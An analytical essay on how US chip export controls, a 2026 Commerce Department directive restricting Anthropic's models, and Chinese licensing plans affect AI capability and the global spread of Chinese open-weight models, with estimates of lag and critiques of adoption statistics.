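The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. These controls affect who can make new models, so their effect should appear in how capable new models are and how many developers make them.

No reliable count of China's total computing power exists. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 data set by Epoch AI and its collaborators, which covers about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China about 15 per cent. The data set covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, so China's true share may be higher.

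Chinese and American training runs differ even more in size. The largest Chinese runs had reached roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by October 2026, according to the Epoch AI data that ChinaTalk cites. Epoch AI estimated about 25 times as much, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025.

The controls are only part of the reason the United States has more chips. American companies also spend far more, which would give the country more chips even under free trade. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the largest American cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion for 2026.

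China has also turned down chips it could have bought, so at least some of its shortage in 2026 was Beijing's choice. In December 2025 Washington agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and by 11 May 2026 officials had licensed nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by then. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200 in order to build up demand for Chinese chips. Tencent's licences alone covered 150,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days at the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved when it trained V3.

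#### How far behind should China be?

A rough calculation helps to judge whether the narrow gap in published models proves that the controls failed. Let a be the ability that ten times more compute adds, s the yearly gain from better software, g the yearly growth in the leaders' compute, and k the follower's shortfall. A follower with equally good methods should trail by

T = a log₁₀(k) / (a log₁₀(g) + s)

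Ho and colleagues estimated a at 0.39 points and s at 0.30. If g is 4 and k is 25, the shortfall puts the follower 0.55 points behind, while the leaders gain 0.53 points a year, so the follower should be about a year behind. The lag becomes fourteen months if a is estimated from the Llama 2 models alone, or nine months if it is estimated from the Llama 3.1 models alone.

Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have been measured at four to eight months behind the frontier. The gap could be this narrow despite the chip shortage, provided Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage in some other way.

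Distillation is the most disputed explanation for China's apparent progress. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China attribute much of that progress to abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and others. Moonshot says that the gains in its K3 model came from changes to the architecture. Distillation and architectural changes could both have contributed, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each did.

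Chinese developers have also adapted to the shortage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after a visit to a Shanghai AI conference, describes the scarcity of compute as a managed condition rather than a crisis. One effect of the scarcity is that engineers spend time making models work on Chinese chips when they could otherwise be improving the models. This lost time would not appear in any benchmark.

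#### The delays of late 2026

The clearest signs that controls delay diffusion come from November. On the 16th the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters article based on unnamed sources, reported that Zhipu had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One source thought the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Its last three came out in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so Kimi K4 would normally be due around January 2027, but the source expected it around the middle of that year.

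However, the rule can hardly have caused the existing delay. It took effect on 19 November, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Reuters' source attributed that delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, which American companies introduced themselves. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such safeguards have a quicker effect because developers use the copied outputs in the later stages of training. He expects the limits on rented chips to have a major impact on the large pre-training runs behind the next flagship models.

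The gap in ability may already be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scores 47. But the index had recently changed its method, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article's projection that the lag could reach nine months depends on distillation becoming harder.

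### The directive of 12 June

Chip controls work slowly because developers keep the chips they have, but the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic took effect within hours. The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world.

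According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and nobody had used it before to cover people of every nationality. The department also had to treat remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had no such authority.

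The department acted after an American company warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the department based its decision on the government's evaluation of the risk. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

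Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for everybody. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records that the department ended the directive on 30 June. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, which better describes what users experienced, since Fable 5 became available again the next day but Mythos 5 remained restricted.

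For more than two weeks, the control cut off ordinary users everywhere from both models at once, which no control on published weights could do. Its effect on the diffusion of AI in general is much less clear.

#### Were the new models a response?

Graylin, a Stanford technology scholar, and Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, argue that three announcements were an immediate market response rather than a coincidence. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June under the permissive MIT licence and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

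R Street's *Model Panic* gives the same date for GLM-5.2, which means the directive cannot have led Zhipu to build the model, because training takes weeks or months. The Korean developers of A.X K2 planned about 70 days for pre-training alone, with further training and testing to follow. Zhipu had also already used the same MIT licence for GLM-4.5 in July 2025. At most, the directive could have moved the release by a few days and changed what the company said about the model.

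A release soon after the directive is also weak evidence by itself, because open-weight models come out so often. If notable ones appear at random at an average rate of λ a week, the chance that at least one appears in a given two-day period is

1 − e^(−2λ/7)

That is 25 per cent for one release a week and 44 per cent for two. Sakana's slogan is better evidence of a response, because it mentions export controls and a company can write a slogan in an afternoon. The marketing was plausibly a response, but the evidence does not support the claim that the models were too.

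Lost trust could matter more in the long run. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Saif Khan, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". He made this prediction during the shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Qwen, but both countries had already chosen Qwen in 2025. They may have wanted protection against American restrictions in general, or just a good free model.

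Governments often build on open weights. An index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by the index's co-author consensusdrift, reports that 40 of them disclose their approach: 17 started from scratch, 19 used only an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. Showing that the directive changed anything would require a rise in projects that use only an existing open-weight model among government projects begun after June 2026.

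### What the adoption figures count

Claims about a shift to Chinese models rely on a few numbers. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models, as does Uren (2026) in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* uses data from Hugging Face. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, repeats figures from an ATOM report.

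| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin and Rosenwasser | Under 2% in late 2024, about 61% in 2026 | Chinese open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter, the later figure among top models only |
| Uren | 60% in August 2026 | Share of American token requests on OpenRouter that went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese |
| Just Security | 41% over a year | Chinese models' share of Hugging Face downloads |
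| Sequoia Capital | 1% in January 2024, 69% in February 2026 | Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models |

The two OpenRouter figures are similar but have different denominators, so one can't be used to confirm the other. Both also leave out anyone who runs a model on private hardware. The congressional report warns that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models for this reason.

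OpenRouter's mix of customers probably biases its data in the other direction, towards open weights. A company that uses only ChatGPT or Claude can buy access directly and has little reason to pay a router, while developers who compare models and switch to cheaper ones are probably drawn to OpenRouter. Suppose that out of every 100 units of AI use, 85 go directly to closed models, 10 run on private copies of open ones and 5 pass through a router, where open models have 60 per cent. The true open-weight share would be 13 per cent, less than a quarter of the router's figure, even though the router misses 10 of those 13 units.

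Share of tokens is also a poor measure of share of spending. According to Uren, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If open models have 60 per cent of tokens and closed models charge 30 times as much per token, open models receive about 5 per cent of spending. If closed models charge five times as much, open models receive 23 per cent.

Download counts don't reliably measure use, because an automated test may fetch the same file every night, while a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people. Just Security's article acknowledges that downloads don't translate directly into products or revenue. Derivatives are easier to link to real effort, but many are only compressed copies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, gives a count of over 100,000 Qwen derivatives in March, while Just Security's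 article gives more than 200,000. The difference may reflect growth or a looser definition.

The two House committees began investigating companies' use of Chinese open-weight models in April 2026 and gathered documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. They concluded that American businesses widely use these models but that much of this use is hard to track. All three companies already used the models and cited performance, cost, speed and flexibility, which helps explain why firms choose them but not how many others do. Uren notes that the report also gives no estimate of what it costs companies to run the models on their own machines, so the price advantage it describes applies to hosted access.

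The investigation may have affected adoption. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. No law required this, but SpaceX's purchase of Cursor in August could explain the plan equally well, since SpaceX develops the competing Grok models. In October, the government formally banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems.

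### What Chinese laboratories have withheld so far

Beijing's draft of 16 October would require companies to get a licence before publishing a very large or highly ranked model. CNAS introduced its commentary from later that month, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by calling the draft a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open models. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, in the Indian Express, argues that almost nothing changes for exporters today.

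Companies have nevertheless become more cautious. Tencent and Moonshot have weakened their new models' cyber abilities, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship.

The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that several laboratories were already keeping their newest weights private in April, before the draft, apparently because they could not afford to train expensive models and then give them away. Ding and Anderson report that Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws before it published GLM-5.3 in August. The same article mentions other pressures, including new safety standards from China's economic planning agency and evidence from the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

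Developers may also have been reacting to earlier signals from the government. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes an 8 July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, possibly including a bar on public release. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, and on 17 July President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source. If the meeting with the ministry had already influenced companies, comparing releases before and after 16 October will understate the effect of Beijing's plans.

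It is too early to measure the effect on diffusion. Observers had been predicting a crackdown since January 2025, but Webster (2026) pointed out in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that open releases had continued. One flagship model released without weights is a small change against that record. Developers also have an incentive to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final, so the draft could increase diffusion for a few months before reducing it.

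### Does denial speed diffusion?

Graylin and Rosenwasser make the strongest causal claim. They argue that three years of chip controls did not open a lasting gap and may have accelerated the loss of America's lead, because Chinese developers had to find cheaper methods that did not depend on American technology and then published the results for free. Their argument contains separate claims about efficiency, openness and foreign demand, and the evidence for each differs.

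The argument that the controls have made developers more efficient is fairly good. Developers short of chips have built models that use little computation for their size. In late November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models three or four times larger. But developers with plenty of chips also want to save compute, so some of this progress would have happened anyway. Nobody has shown that the efficiency gained under pressure outweighs the compute that the controls took away.

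Openness has many other possible causes. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two American shocks to Chinese developers in 2022: the chip controls in October and the release of ChatGPT weeks later. The two came so close together that their effects are nearly impossible to separate. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists prestige, a wish to undercut the revenue of closed American companies, and low training costs among the reasons for openness. Meta had no shortage of chips when it published its Llama models, so developers don't have to be denied chips to choose openness. Some Chinese laboratories also began closing their models in 2026 while the controls were still in place, which is hard to explain if the controls had kept them open.

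The June shutdown gave foreign customers a concrete reason to want weights that nobody can switch off. The growing use of Chinese models on OpenRouter and as bases for fine-tunes is consistent with that, but the growth began in 2024, long before the shutdown, and price explains much of it.

The evidence that controls buy time is stronger for the newest models, because company insiders link expected delays to particular measures. But these sources are unnamed, their employers would benefit if the US government relaxed the rules, and the longest delays are forecasts. The controls also failed to prevent some of the most important releases. Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List when it published the model that, according to the congressional report, US government testers called the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

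The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about capability and the other about use. The same control could delay the next flagship Chinese model by six months and also lead a foreign ministry to adopt the current one.

The rule on rented chips may soon provide a better test, because it does not affect all Chinese developers equally. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. Suppose Moonshot's interval between major releases grows from six months to twelve and DeepSeek's from six to eight. The estimated effect of the rule is then

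(12 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 4 months

Safeguards against distillation do not affect this comparison if they slow both companies equally. The estimate would be too low if Moonshot found other chips, and the company has already been trying to rent more in Europe. The estimate also would not measure foreign demand. That would require a survey of companies and governments about the models they run on their own machines.
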